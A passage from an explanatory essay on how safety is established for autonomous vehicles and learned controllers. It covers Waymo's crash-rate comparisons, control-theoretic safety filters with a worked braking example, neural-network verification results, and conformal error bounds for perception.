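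That adjustment favours Waymo, and the true figure may differ between cities. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74 per cent lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes, where it has no reliable estimate of how many are missing. If the police miss some of those too, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

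The choice of benchmark matters more. Waymo's cars work mostly where people want rides, and those streets may be more dangerous than the city average, so the company adjusts the human rate to match where its cars drive. The adjusted rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates are close, at 0.67 and 0.56. Most of the difference between the reductions it claims in the two cities, 90 and 71 per cent, therefore comes from the benchmark. Still, Waymo's whole advantage would disappear only if the human rate for all five areas were more than five times too high.

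The average for human drivers includes people who drive drunk or exhausted. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol played a part in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. A sober and attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat. Whether a lower average is enough at all is a moral question.

Other choices affect which crashes count. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to them. Waymo says police data also leave out such vehicles, so including them would bias the comparison against it. That is a fair reason, but neither count would include a robotaxi that delayed a fire engine. Waymo also needs a police report to classify an injury as serious, and marks the crash as unknown if the report has not arrived. With only three serious crashes on record, one late report would change the count noticeably, but not the overall conclusion.

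Outsiders can check part of this work. Waymo counts its crashes from reports that it must by law send to NHTSA, and it publishes a list of the ones it used. The human benchmark depends more on judgement. When Waymo announced in September 2026 that at least 841 people had "unequivocally" avoided injury, it was subtracting a count of its own crashes from an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had. The evidence for a large reduction in injuries is good, but the exact number is much less certain than "unequivocally" suggests.

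### New software and new cities

A crash rate describes the vehicles and roads it was measured on. If the parcel company updates its software, the miles driven before the update are evidence about the new version only to the extent that it is at least as safe as the old one, which the crash statistics cannot establish. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempted repair may introduce a new fault, and that the possible increase in risk has no upper limit. The only way they found to gain confidence in a repair from experience alone was to run the system for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. The problem is worse for a neural network, because developers cannot confine a repair to one part of it.

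A record of safe updates is only modest evidence that the next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini reasoned that if a development method has succeeded in all n attempts so far, an observer with no other information should give the next attempt a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. By the same reasoning, after 20 safe updates the next would still have a one in 22 chance of being unsafe. The real risk may be higher, because nobody can confirm within a few weeks that an update has met a very demanding target.

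A new city raises a similar problem because its junctions, weather and habits are different. This causes a distribution shift, a difference between the data a component was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same program can have very different reliability for different users, and they knew of no way to convert a failure rate from one environment to another.

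Waymo's record in Atlanta illustrates how quickly a company can replace the missing evidence. After about 5.4 million miles there, Waymo reported a statistically significant 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. This suggests that its safety carried over to unfamiliar streets, at least for common kinds of crash. But human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over that distance, and would have a 30 per cent chance of having none. A record of no such crashes in Atlanta was therefore very weak evidence, at that stage, that Waymo's cars caused less severe harm than human drivers.

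Waymo is expanding to new roads and a new vehicle. In July 2026 it was preparing driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and had begun testing its latest driving system in a new car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. It also planned driverless tests on motorways in Dallas, a type of road its published benchmarks don't cover. Its existing record gives some reason to expect good results, but the company will have to measure its performance again under these new conditions.

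### How airliners earned their record

Airliners seem to contradict this, since regulators approve them before they carry passengers and they are extremely safe. In *Rational Accidents*, the sociologist John Downer argues that tests and calculations could not have proved such reliability in advance, because no test reproduces everything an aircraft will meet in service and engineers have to judge which differences matter. He thinks manufacturers succeeded because they kept their designs stable. Airlines flew similar aircraft for decades, investigators studied the crashes, and manufacturers corrected the weaknesses they found. Engineers could then predict a new model's reliability from the record of its predecessors, provided it did not differ much from them.

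Littlewood and Strigini also say that in conventional engineering, small, stepwise changes to a trusted design are a good reason for confidence. They add that this works less well for software, because engineers have no reliable measure of how similar two programs are. A small change to the code can have a large effect on behaviour.

Many engineers would give the development process more of the credit. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that its systems met their safety requirements. They trace the accidents to flaws in the requirements themselves. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a single faulty sensor could cause a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down, and the engineers had not dealt with that hazard.

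Both explanations fit the 737 MAX. The engineers made a mistake in their requirements while adding a new function to an aircraft type with decades of service. The two causes are hard to separate in aviation's record, because manufacturers followed a strict process and changed their designs slowly at the same time. Downer's argument gives a reason to doubt that a similar process would produce similar safety in a design with no comparable history, though it does not show that the process was useless.

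Road vehicles have an advantage here, because a large fleet accumulates experience quickly. A thousand vans driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover about 17 million miles in four weeks, enough to compare their injury rate with the human average. The failure-free test for deaths would take about 15 months. If the company updates the software every four weeks, those miles would be spread across about 16 versions.

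The company could update less often, or release each version to a few vans first and watch for a rise in injuries before extending it to the rest. Either measure would leave any known weakness in the vans for longer. The company could also separate the parts that need frequent retraining from a simpler part that limits what they can make the van do. If that simpler part stayed the same between versions, its earlier miles would still count as evidence, and engineers might understand it well enough to justify the strong prior that a neural network lacks.

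## Safety filters from control theory

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it controls. It checks each proposed command and changes any that would take the machine into a state where harm is no longer avoidable. The parcel company could retrain its driving network every four weeks without changing the filter, because the filter applies the same check whatever produced the command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) counts this among the method's main advantages. Proving safety does not become harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the proof when the controller changes.

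### Why obeying the rules now is not enough

Suppose the van's only rule is that it must not touch an obstacle. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not broken the rule, but no driver or computer can stop it from hitting the wall. A filter that acted only after the rule was broken would always be too late.

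Control theory therefore separates two sets of states. A state is the list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, such as the car's speed and distance from the wall. The allowed set contains every state that breaks no rule. The safe set contains only the states from which the machine can still avoid harm forever with the control it has. The speeding car is in the allowed set but outside the safe set.

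A set of states S is *forward invariant* under a particular controller if a machine that starts in S never leaves it. In symbols, if x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S at every later time t. The property depends on the controller. For example, a car may stay in a set with an alert driver but soon leave it with a drunk one. A set is *control invariant* if at least one controller can keep the machine in it without exceeding the machine's physical limits. The largest control invariant set within the rules is the *viability kernel*, and no controller can prevent a breach of the rules once the machine is outside it.

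A proof of forward invariance applies to all future times, so it does not require hundreds of millions of test miles. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the machine, so it holds on the road only to the extent that the model is accurate there.

### A braking car

A car is travelling straight towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. Its speed is v, and its brakes can slow it by at most a. An emergency stop takes a distance of v²/(2a), so the distance left over afterwards is

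h = d − v²/(2a)

The car can still avoid the obstacle if h is at least zero, and the states that meet this condition form the safe set. Suppose the car is 40 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), on a dry road where it can brake at 8 m/s². Stopping takes 25 metres, so h is 15 metres.

The filter must keep h from falling below zero. Let u be the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and the stopping distance changes at the rate vu/a, so

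dh/dt = −v − vu/a

Under full braking (u = −a), the two terms cancel and h stays constant, so the safe set is forward invariant. With any gentler command, h falls while the car is moving.

A filter could let h fall to zero and then brake as hard as possible. A barrier condition makes the intervention more gradual by limiting how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The closer the car is to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all. Substituting the expression for dh/dt and solving for u gives the highest acceleration that the filter permits:

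u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With α = 1 per second, the limit is 8 × (15/20 − 1) = −2 m/s². If the driving network outputs a command to hold speed, the filter makes the car brake gently instead. If the command is to brake harder than 2 m/s², the filter leaves it unchanged. If the network keeps commanding the car to hold its speed, the limit tightens, and after one second h is about 5.5 metres and the filter is braking the car at about 5 m/s².

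Engineers choose α. If they set it to 0.5 per second, the filter would already require braking at 5 m/s² in the starting state. At 2 per second, it would still let the car accelerate at 4 m/s² but would have to brake harder later. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off in general terms: a higher rate restricts the controller less but makes the filter more short-sighted.

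Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s². The stopping distance doubles to 50 metres, so h is −10 metres. The car is in the same place at the same speed and still has not broken any rule, but even with full braking it will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. To prevent the crash, the filter would have had to start braking at least 10 metres earlier.

### The main designs

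The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered a design called Simplex. It pairs a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor predicts the state that the next command would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through, and otherwise the backup takes over. For the car, the backup is full braking. The driving network's commands would go through unchanged until h was almost zero, and then the car would brake at 8 m/s².

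Passengers would find this unpleasant. The system could also switch rapidly between the two controllers, which causes wear. Engineers can avoid rapid switching by leaving the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as the car having stopped. Because the switch is simple, it is easier to certify. ASTM International, a standards body, published a standard for such filters on unmanned aircraft in 2017, and its 2021 revision allows other kinds of filter.

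A *control barrier function* is a function like h for which the machine can always satisfy the barrier condition without exceeding its physical limits. At each moment, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the one that the controller proposed:

minimise (u − u_proposed)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and the limits on u

For the car, the filter applies the proposed acceleration or the limit, whichever is lower. With several controls, choosing the action becomes a small, standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Finding h is much harder. The stopping-distance formula gives h for a car on a straight road, but many more complicated machines have no comparable formula. Engineers often settle for a safe set that is smaller than it could be, so the filter intervenes more than it needs to.

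*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the largest safe set directly. The computer typically divides the possible states into a grid and works backwards from the harmful ones. For each point, it calculates whether the best available control could still avoid harm, even under the worst disturbances included in the model. A filter based on this set is as permissive as the model allows. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 values per variable, a machine with two variables needs 10,000 points and one with six needs a trillion. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) consider the method too computationally demanding to run in real time for machines with many variables. They use it on a four-variable example to see how much of the true safe set faster filters recover.

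A *predictive filter* makes a new plan at every step. It searches for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the proposed command, breaks no rule for the next few seconds and ends in a small set of states where the machine can stay safely for ever, such as standing still off the road. Engineers have to find only that small set in advance, but the computer must solve a larger optimisation problem while the machine is moving.

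*Backup-based filters* avoid the search by simulating one prepared manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop. This takes little computation, but the filter can be needlessly cautious, rejecting a safe plan because the prepared manoeuvre would fail partway through it. Suppose the van must never stop on a level crossing. One such filter, Model Predictive Shielding, checks only whether the van could follow its controller for one more short step and then brake safely. At some point on the approach, braking one step later would leave the van on the rails, so the filter always stops it before the crossing, even if the line is clear.

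A newer filter, gatekeeper, also checks whether it can switch to the backup later. For example, it might find that the van can drive on for four seconds, clear the rails and then stop. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper avoids overriding the controller in every state where Model Predictive Shielding does, and sometimes in others. But gatekeeper has to predict what the controller will do during those four seconds, which is easier with a planner that commits to a path than with a neural network that reacts to each new camera image.

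| Design | What engineers must supply | Computing while the machine runs | How cautious it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A verified backup controller, and a safe set or a way to simulate the backup | Very little, or one simulation | Intervenes late and abruptly |
| Control barrier function | A function h that is valid within the machine's limits | A small optimisation | Intervenes earlier and gradually, depending on h and α |
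| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Limits on the possible disturbances | Little if computed in advance, otherwise often too much | As little as the model allows |
| Predictive filter | A small final safe set | A larger optimisation | Depends on how far ahead it plans |
| Backup-based filter | A backup manoeuvre and a small final safe set | One or more simulations | Depends on the manoeuvre and on when the filter may start it |

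All of these filters also need a model of how the machine moves. Hobbs and colleagues simulated two switching filters and two barrier filters on a problem equivalent to the braking car. All four allowed a similar range of states, though the barrier filters were slightly more cautious. So the choice of filter for a simple machine depends mainly on how smoothly the filter intervenes, while for a complex machine it depends more on what engineers can compute.

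### The F-16's ground collision system

The US Air Force has used a filter of this kind on F-16 fighters since autumn 2014, with a human pilot as the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, repeatedly simulates a single recovery manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. It compares the predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control and returns it to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

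In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. As the instructor called for the third time, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

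The developers had to decide how long the system should wait before acting. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from this that pilots would not find an intervention a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the manoeuvre could still work.

The system's first priority was to do no harm, its second was not to interfere with the pilot, and its third was to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them with no protection. Pilots were also more willing to trust the system because they could switch it off.

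For the same reasons, the developers designed Auto GCAS not to intervene during landing, during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when a part it relies on has failed. The pilot is responsible for safety in those conditions. The parcel company's van has no pilot, so its filter would have to work in every condition in which the van drives.

Hobbs and colleagues also cite a reliability of 98 per cent for Auto GCAS, and knowing this figure increased test pilots' trust in the system. This reliability may be very good for a last defence behind a trained pilot, who seldom flies at the ground by mistake. A filter that often had to correct its controller would need to be more reliable.

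### Less cautious filters

A filter that stops a van too often makes it useless for deliveries. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in their earlier design, Perception Simplex. Perception Simplex uses laser measurements and a verifiable geometric method to find obstacles that the driving network has missed, and then brings the car to a full stop. Because it cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, it also stops for obstacles that the car would have passed safely.

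The new design lets the filter use the network's estimate of the lane markings, although safety layers usually exclude unverified information. With this estimate, the filter still brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane. If a plan is unsafe, the filter can also send the planner the obstacle's location and check a revised plan, instead of overriding the first one at once.

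The team tested the use of lane markings in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design in each situation. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed commands recorded on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car driven by the unfiltered network crashed every time, while the cars with filters always stopped. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no car crashed, but the car finished its route in only one of ten runs with the older filter, compared with seven with the new one and all ten without a filter. The completed runs took about 15 seconds with either filter and 10.5 seconds without.

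The exchange with the planner was tested in a separate simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an undetected obstacle in its lane, because the planner sometimes changed lanes early enough that the car didn't need an emergency stop.

These improvements are large, even for so few runs. But the safety proof assumes that obstacles are stationary and the sensors work, and it covers only missed obstacles. Bansal and colleagues argue that using the lane markings does not weaken this guarantee because lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning that neither uses the other's output. But both use the same sensors, so the same glare or heavy rain could cause both to fail. If the network misses an obstacle and misplaces the lane markings, the new filter may only release the accelerator where the old one would have braked. The team's analysis confirms that the new design is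 then riskier than the old one, though no riskier than having no filter. They treat this case as outside the guarantee, but a manufacturer would need to know how often both failures occur together.

In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) reduce caution differently. They train the controller together with a second network that sets α, so the barrier condition can be stricter in some states than in others. A final calculation changes any forbidden command to a permitted one, whatever the networks have learned.

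In the first simulation, a moving point had to reach a goal among three obstacles. Each system was scored on how far its commands departed from those of a simple controller that ignored safety, with lower scores being better. With a badly chosen fixed α, the filter scored 1,095 and the point never reached the goal. With a well-chosen fixed α, it scored 379. The jointly trained system averaged 226. None of these three violated a constraint, but a network that was only penalised for unsafe commands during training did so in 2.7 per cent of checks.

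The average of 226 comes from five training runs with a standard deviation of 95, so the size of the advantage over the well-tuned filter is uncertain. The task was also easier than driving in that the point could change its velocity instantly and had no stopping distance. The method assumes that engineers already have a valid barrier function, which is the hardest part to obtain for many machines. The method again produced no violations in a second simulation, in which an aircraft had to avoid restricted areas.

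### What the guarantee depends on

Hobbs and colleagues describe a verified filter as one that guarantees safety for all time, regardless of the controller, so nobody would need to trust the driving network. The mathematics supports this guarantee only if the model is accurate, the machine can carry out the filter's commands, and a permitted command always exists. The filter also needs the true state as input, which a neural network may be supplying.

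On the wet road, the proof no longer applies because the model is wrong. A filter designed for braking at 8 m/s² would calculate that the car had 15 metres to spare and command gentle braking, when a crash was already unavoidable. Engineers can instead design for the worst case with a robust barrier function, which satisfies the barrier condition under every disturbance within a stated range. If the range includes a wet road with braking at 4 m/s², the filter must allow 50 metres for stopping rather than 25, even in dry weather. If the road is icy, the true braking limit may still be outside the range.

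Other people's behaviour is harder to model than a car's brakes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres in front of a car that had 40 metres of clear road. On a dry road, h drops at once from 15 metres to −5, even though the filter has worked as designed. To stop for anyone who might appear 10 metres ahead, the car would have to stay below about 45 km/h on a dry road and 32 km/h on a wet one, even if its brakes acted instantly. Engineers can include such pedestrians in the model, but they then have to decide how many improbable events the car should slow down for.

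A filter may also enforce its constraint and still cause a different failure. For example, a filter that keeps a balancing robot away from a wall might make it fall over. Choi and colleagues show that a barrier function can keep the protected quantity within bounds while causing other parts of the state to grow without limit, and they give mathematical conditions under which the whole state stays bounded.

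A barrier function that looks reasonable can fail if it ignores the machine's physical limits. Suppose engineers set h equal to the distance d, with α = 1 per second. At 20 metres per second, the barrier condition would hold until the car was 20 metres from the obstacle. But the car needs 25 metres to stop, so the filter would intervene too late to prevent a collision by braking. The stopping-distance formula avoids this error but still assumes that the brakes respond immediately. If they take half a second, the car travels another 10 metres, which uses up two-thirds of its 15-metre margin.

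Constraints can also conflict. If the van must brake at 6 m/s² or more to avoid an obstacle ahead, but a lorry close behind will hit it if it brakes at more than 3 m/s², no command satisfies both constraints. Hobbs and colleagues discuss an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to enter forbidden airspace. With separate filters, it could avoid the ground first and then cross the boundary. A single combined filter might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs far more and takes longer to develop. If no such manoeuvre exists, the equations don't determine which constraint to violate, so somebody must have decided that in advance.

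Most filters also need a safe state to fall back on. A car can stop, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. However, a van that has stopped in front of a fire engine is in its safe set only because the rules omit the fire engine. There may be no safe fallback for the AI Clinician's sepsis patients, because withholding fluid is itself a treatment decision and no dose keeps a very ill patient safe indefinitely. Doctors also have no model of the patient as dependable as the formula for a braking car.

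Even with a sound filter, the quality of the controller matters. Zhao and colleagues found that a network with a filter added after training got stuck between obstacles more often than their jointly trained system. Hobbs and colleagues say that a filter should increase confidence in a system but cannot replace all confidence in its controller. If a driving network outputs a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the filter independently catches 98 per cent of such commands, one will get through about once in 50,000 hours. Reducing the network's rate of dangerous commands to a tenth would extend this to 500,000 hours, as would raising the filter's success rate to 99.8 per cent.

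## Guarantees when a neural network does the seeing

The braking filter uses the true distance to the obstacle to calculate how hard the car must brake. In the parcel company's van, a neural network estimates that distance from camera images, so the guarantee holds only if the filter allows for the network's errors.

Suppose the network estimates that an obstacle is 40 metres away while the car is travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road. The margin h left after an emergency stop appears to be 15 metres, and the filter requires braking at 2 m/s². If the network may overestimate the distance by up to 5 metres, the filter must use 35 metres instead, which reduces h to 10 metres and the highest permitted acceleration to 8 × (10/20 − 1) = −4 m/s². The car then brakes twice as hard, often unnecessarily, because the actual error may be much smaller than 5 metres.

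With a larger error, the system may not detect that a crash is already unavoidable. If the network overestimates the distance by 16 metres, the obstacle is 24 metres away and the car needs 25 metres to stop. The car would hit the obstacle at 4 m/s even under full braking, but a filter that uses the reported distance would command only gentle braking.

Engineers therefore need a limit on the error. They can try to prove one, estimate one from data, or detect the images for which it may not hold. They also need a filter that can use the limit.

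### Proving how a network responds to small changes

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network's output has some property for a whole range of inputs. The usual property is local robustness. Let f be a network that classifies images and x₀ a particular image. The network is robust at x₀ within ε if

f(x) = f(x₀) for every image x in which no value differs from x₀ by more than ε

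The values are pixel brightnesses, three per pixel in a colour image. With ε = 2/255, each value may change by up to two steps on a scale of 255, which people would hardly notice. For a network that estimates distance, the property could be that the estimate stays between 37 and 42 metres.

Engineers cannot test every such image, because even a photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has up to 5³⁰⁷² versions within 2/255. A verifier instead calculates bounds on each neuron's output, layer by layer. For example, a tiny network might have two neurons and one input x between −1 and 1. The first neuron outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, the second outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation puts the sum between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two outputs are never both positive.

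To prove that the sum stays below 1.5, the verifier can split the range at zero and repeat the calculation for each half. In each half, one neuron is always zero, so the sum cannot exceed 1. This method is called branch and bound. Each further neuron that needs a split can double the number of cases, so the verifier may run out of time. The best tools reduce the number of splits by recording how each neuron's limits depend on the input.

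Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe how far such tools have come in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 cases, each with a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182, which makes 94 per cent in total. But nearly a third of the cases concerned text classifiers with only about 4,000 weights. Its results on other tasks varied widely:

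| Network | Input | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions) | 5 numbers | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16 (classifies photographs) | 224 × 224 pixels | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO (locates objects) | 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Two vision transformers (classify photographs) | 32 × 32 pixels | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
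| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty depends on more than size. VGGNet-16 has 138 million weights and the transformers fewer than 80,000, but transformers contain operations that are harder to bound. Some of the VGGNet-16 cases also allow only one pixel to change. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. That claim is hard to check because the task's designers had already removed most images with counterexamples. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers on other tasks as incorrect.

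The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for a van. The best of the three networks recognised 96 per cent of German test signs, but no tool proved robustness in any of the 45 cases. In 36 of them, α,β-CROWN found a permitted change that made the network misread the sign.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but they lose accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one network trained for ε = 2/255 classified 84 per cent of the test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66 per cent. A network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255 classified 57 per cent correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35 per cent. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each property, which is far too long for a check made while a van is being driven.

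The verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, whereas the van's computer rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to supply proofs that other software can check.

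Even a correct proof of local robustness shows only that the network's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original image, it will also miss the pedestrian in every altered version the proof covers. A proof about single images also does not establish that the vehicle is safe, because each command affects what the camera records next. In *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*, Sasaki and colleagues report on a separate competition that checks the combined behaviour of a network and the machine it controls.

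### Estimating the error from data

Conformal prediction gives a statistical limit on the error without any analysis of the network. Engineers collect calibration cases, in which they compare the network's estimate with an accurate measurement. Suppose they have 999 errors and accept a 1 per cent chance that the next one exceeds the limit. They sort the errors by size and take the 990th smallest as the limit q. With n errors and a permitted miss rate δ, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, and the guarantee is

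P(next error ≤ q) ≥ 1 − δ

The 999 old errors and the new one make 1,000, and the new one is equally likely to have any rank among them. It exceeds q only if it is one of the ten largest, and the probability of that is 1 per cent.

This requires the errors to be exchangeable. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) defines errors as exchangeable if their joint probability distribution stays the same in any order. Errors from 1,000 randomly chosen journeys are exchangeable. If the engineers recorded the first 999 in summer and the next journey is in snow, the errors are not exchangeable and the guarantee no longer applies.

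The 1 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. They have only one set, and for slightly under half of the possible sets the true miss rate is above 1 per cent. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stronger guarantee that applies to the particular set collected, but it requires the errors to be independent and to follow the same distribution. The engineers would have to set their limit at the 995th smallest error to be at least 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than 1 per cent of errors.

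A miss rate of 1 per cent per frame is poor for driving. At ten frames a second, the error would exceed the limit once every ten seconds on average. Consecutive frames are similar, so the misses may occur in clusters, perhaps throughout the second in which a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Engineers therefore cannot treat the frames of one journey as independent calibration cases.

A common workaround, according to *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), is to calibrate each moment of the journey separately and divide the permitted miss rate among the moments. A one-minute journey has 600 frames, so each frame could miss only once in 60,000 journeys. The engineers would need at least 59,999 calibration journeys to set such a limit.

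Treating a whole journey as one case is more efficient. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) scores each run by its largest error, so the error stays within the limit at every sampled moment of a new run with the chosen probability. With 999 one-minute journeys, the engineers would again take the 990th smallest score as the limit. This limit is larger because each score comes from the worst moment of a journey, and the error would still exceed it in about five of the 480 minutes that a van drives in an eight-hour day. Reducing this to one minute in a million would take at least 999,999 calibration journeys. Conformal prediction therefore needs very long tests for rare failures, as does measuring crash rates directly.

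The filter can also undermine the guarantee. Suppose the engineers calibrate the network, find a limit of 5 metres and build it into the filter. The van then brakes earlier and approaches obstacles differently, so the camera records different images and the errors measured during calibration may no longer be representative. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* deals with the same problem by estimating how much the new safety margins could change the errors and adjusting the limit to allow for that change.

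Changes in the surroundings are harder to estimate. The planning method in *When Environments Shift* (2026) is designed for changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms, after which engineers cannot simply reuse the old calibration data. If they know the maximum difference between the old and new conditions, they can enlarge the limit to preserve the guarantee, as *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) explains, but nobody knows that maximum in advance for a new city.

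Adaptive conformal inference avoids this assumption by adjusting the limit as the system runs, widening it after a miss and narrowing it slightly after a success. But *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) relies on a theorem that controls only the long-run average miss rate. A van could meet a 1 per cent target with 990 good frames and ten consecutive misses in front of a pedestrian. The method also needs the true distance after each estimate, which the van may be unable to measure.

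### Detecting unfamiliar images

Since these guarantees weaken when conditions change, engineers want the van to detect images unlike those it was trained on. A detector gives each image a score s for how unusual it is and raises an alarm if s exceeds a threshold. Some detectors use the network's confidence. Others measure how far the network's internal representation of the image is from those of the training images, or use a second network that has learned to reconstruct familiar images and reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly.

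Engineers can control the rate of false alarms. If they score 999 familiar images and set the threshold at the 990th smallest score, a new familiar image will cause an alarm at most 1 per cent of the time. There is no similar guarantee that the detector will notice an unfamiliar image, because nobody has a representative sample of unanticipated things. Developers usually test detectors on images from some other collection, but a detector that does well on those may still miss a fallen tree.

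False alarms are a problem too. At ten frames a second, if 1 per cent of frames cause a false alarm, there is one about every ten seconds, and the van cannot stop each time. It could wait for alarms in five consecutive frames before braking, but at 20 m/s it would travel about another 10 metres in that time.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error, because the network may correctly recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume and fail on an image that looks ordinary. Burton and colleagues' example, in which a network's classification of a pedestrian changed between two frames that looked the same to a human, would be difficult for a detector. A detector's warning is therefore most useful as a reason to slow down, and the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the distance estimate is right.

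### Filters that allow for imperfect perception

Researchers have adapted safety filters to several limits of perception. In *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, Smaili and Berkane (2025) designed a filter for machines with a limited sensing range. It applies the barrier condition only near obstacles, introducing it gradually so that the commands stay smooth. Their proof assumes that what the machine senses within that range is correct.

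In *ORN-CBF*, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025) use a neural network to construct the safe set while a robot moves through unknown surroundings. From a map of the observed obstacles, the filter calculates

h = d − r

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle and r is a correction from the network that can never be negative. For the braking car, r should be the stopping distance. Because r only ever reduces h, the calculated safe set cannot include any observed obstacle, whatever the network has learned. But if the network outputs 10 metres when the car needs 25 to stop, the set will include states from which a crash is unavoidable. The method also assumes that the robot knows its own state exactly, and it leaves out objects that suddenly appear from behind something else.

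Verification tools can check some learned safety functions directly. The 2026 competition included 12 small networks for control tasks with two to six variables. The tools had to check whether each network's safe set satisfied every constraint and was forward invariant throughout a bounded range of states. The three best tools on this task proved both properties for six networks and found counterexamples for the other six.

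*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) deals with errors in perception itself. Its filter protects against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input calculated to mislead a network. At every step, a verification tool works out the range of estimates the network could have produced if an attacker had changed each input value by up to ε. The filter then widens this range by the network's ordinary error. For the car, the resulting range might be 35 to 44 metres to the obstacle.

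The filter lets a command through only if it would keep the machine in the safe set from every state in that range, even under the worst disturbance in the model. Otherwise it chooses the command with the best worst case. Rober and colleagues prove that a machine that starts in the safe set stays there, on two main conditions:

- Near the edge of the safe set, one direction of control must be safe for a whole group of neighbouring states. Braking meets this condition for the car, whatever the exact distance. Steering around a tree may not, because the car should go left from some positions and right from others.
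- The range of possible states must be small enough for one such direction to suffice. Engineers can check the first condition in advance, but the machine has to check this one while it is running.

They tested the filter on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s along a runway that extended 10 metres to either side of the centre line. A network estimated the aircraft's position from camera images. In the example they show, an attack with ε = 0.021 steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, while the filtered aircraft stayed on it. At one point the range of possible positions extended beyond the edge, and the filter commanded the sharpest available right turn. The team also simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the images, and all stayed on the runway. Each step took about 0.032 seconds to calculate, within the 0.1 seconds available.

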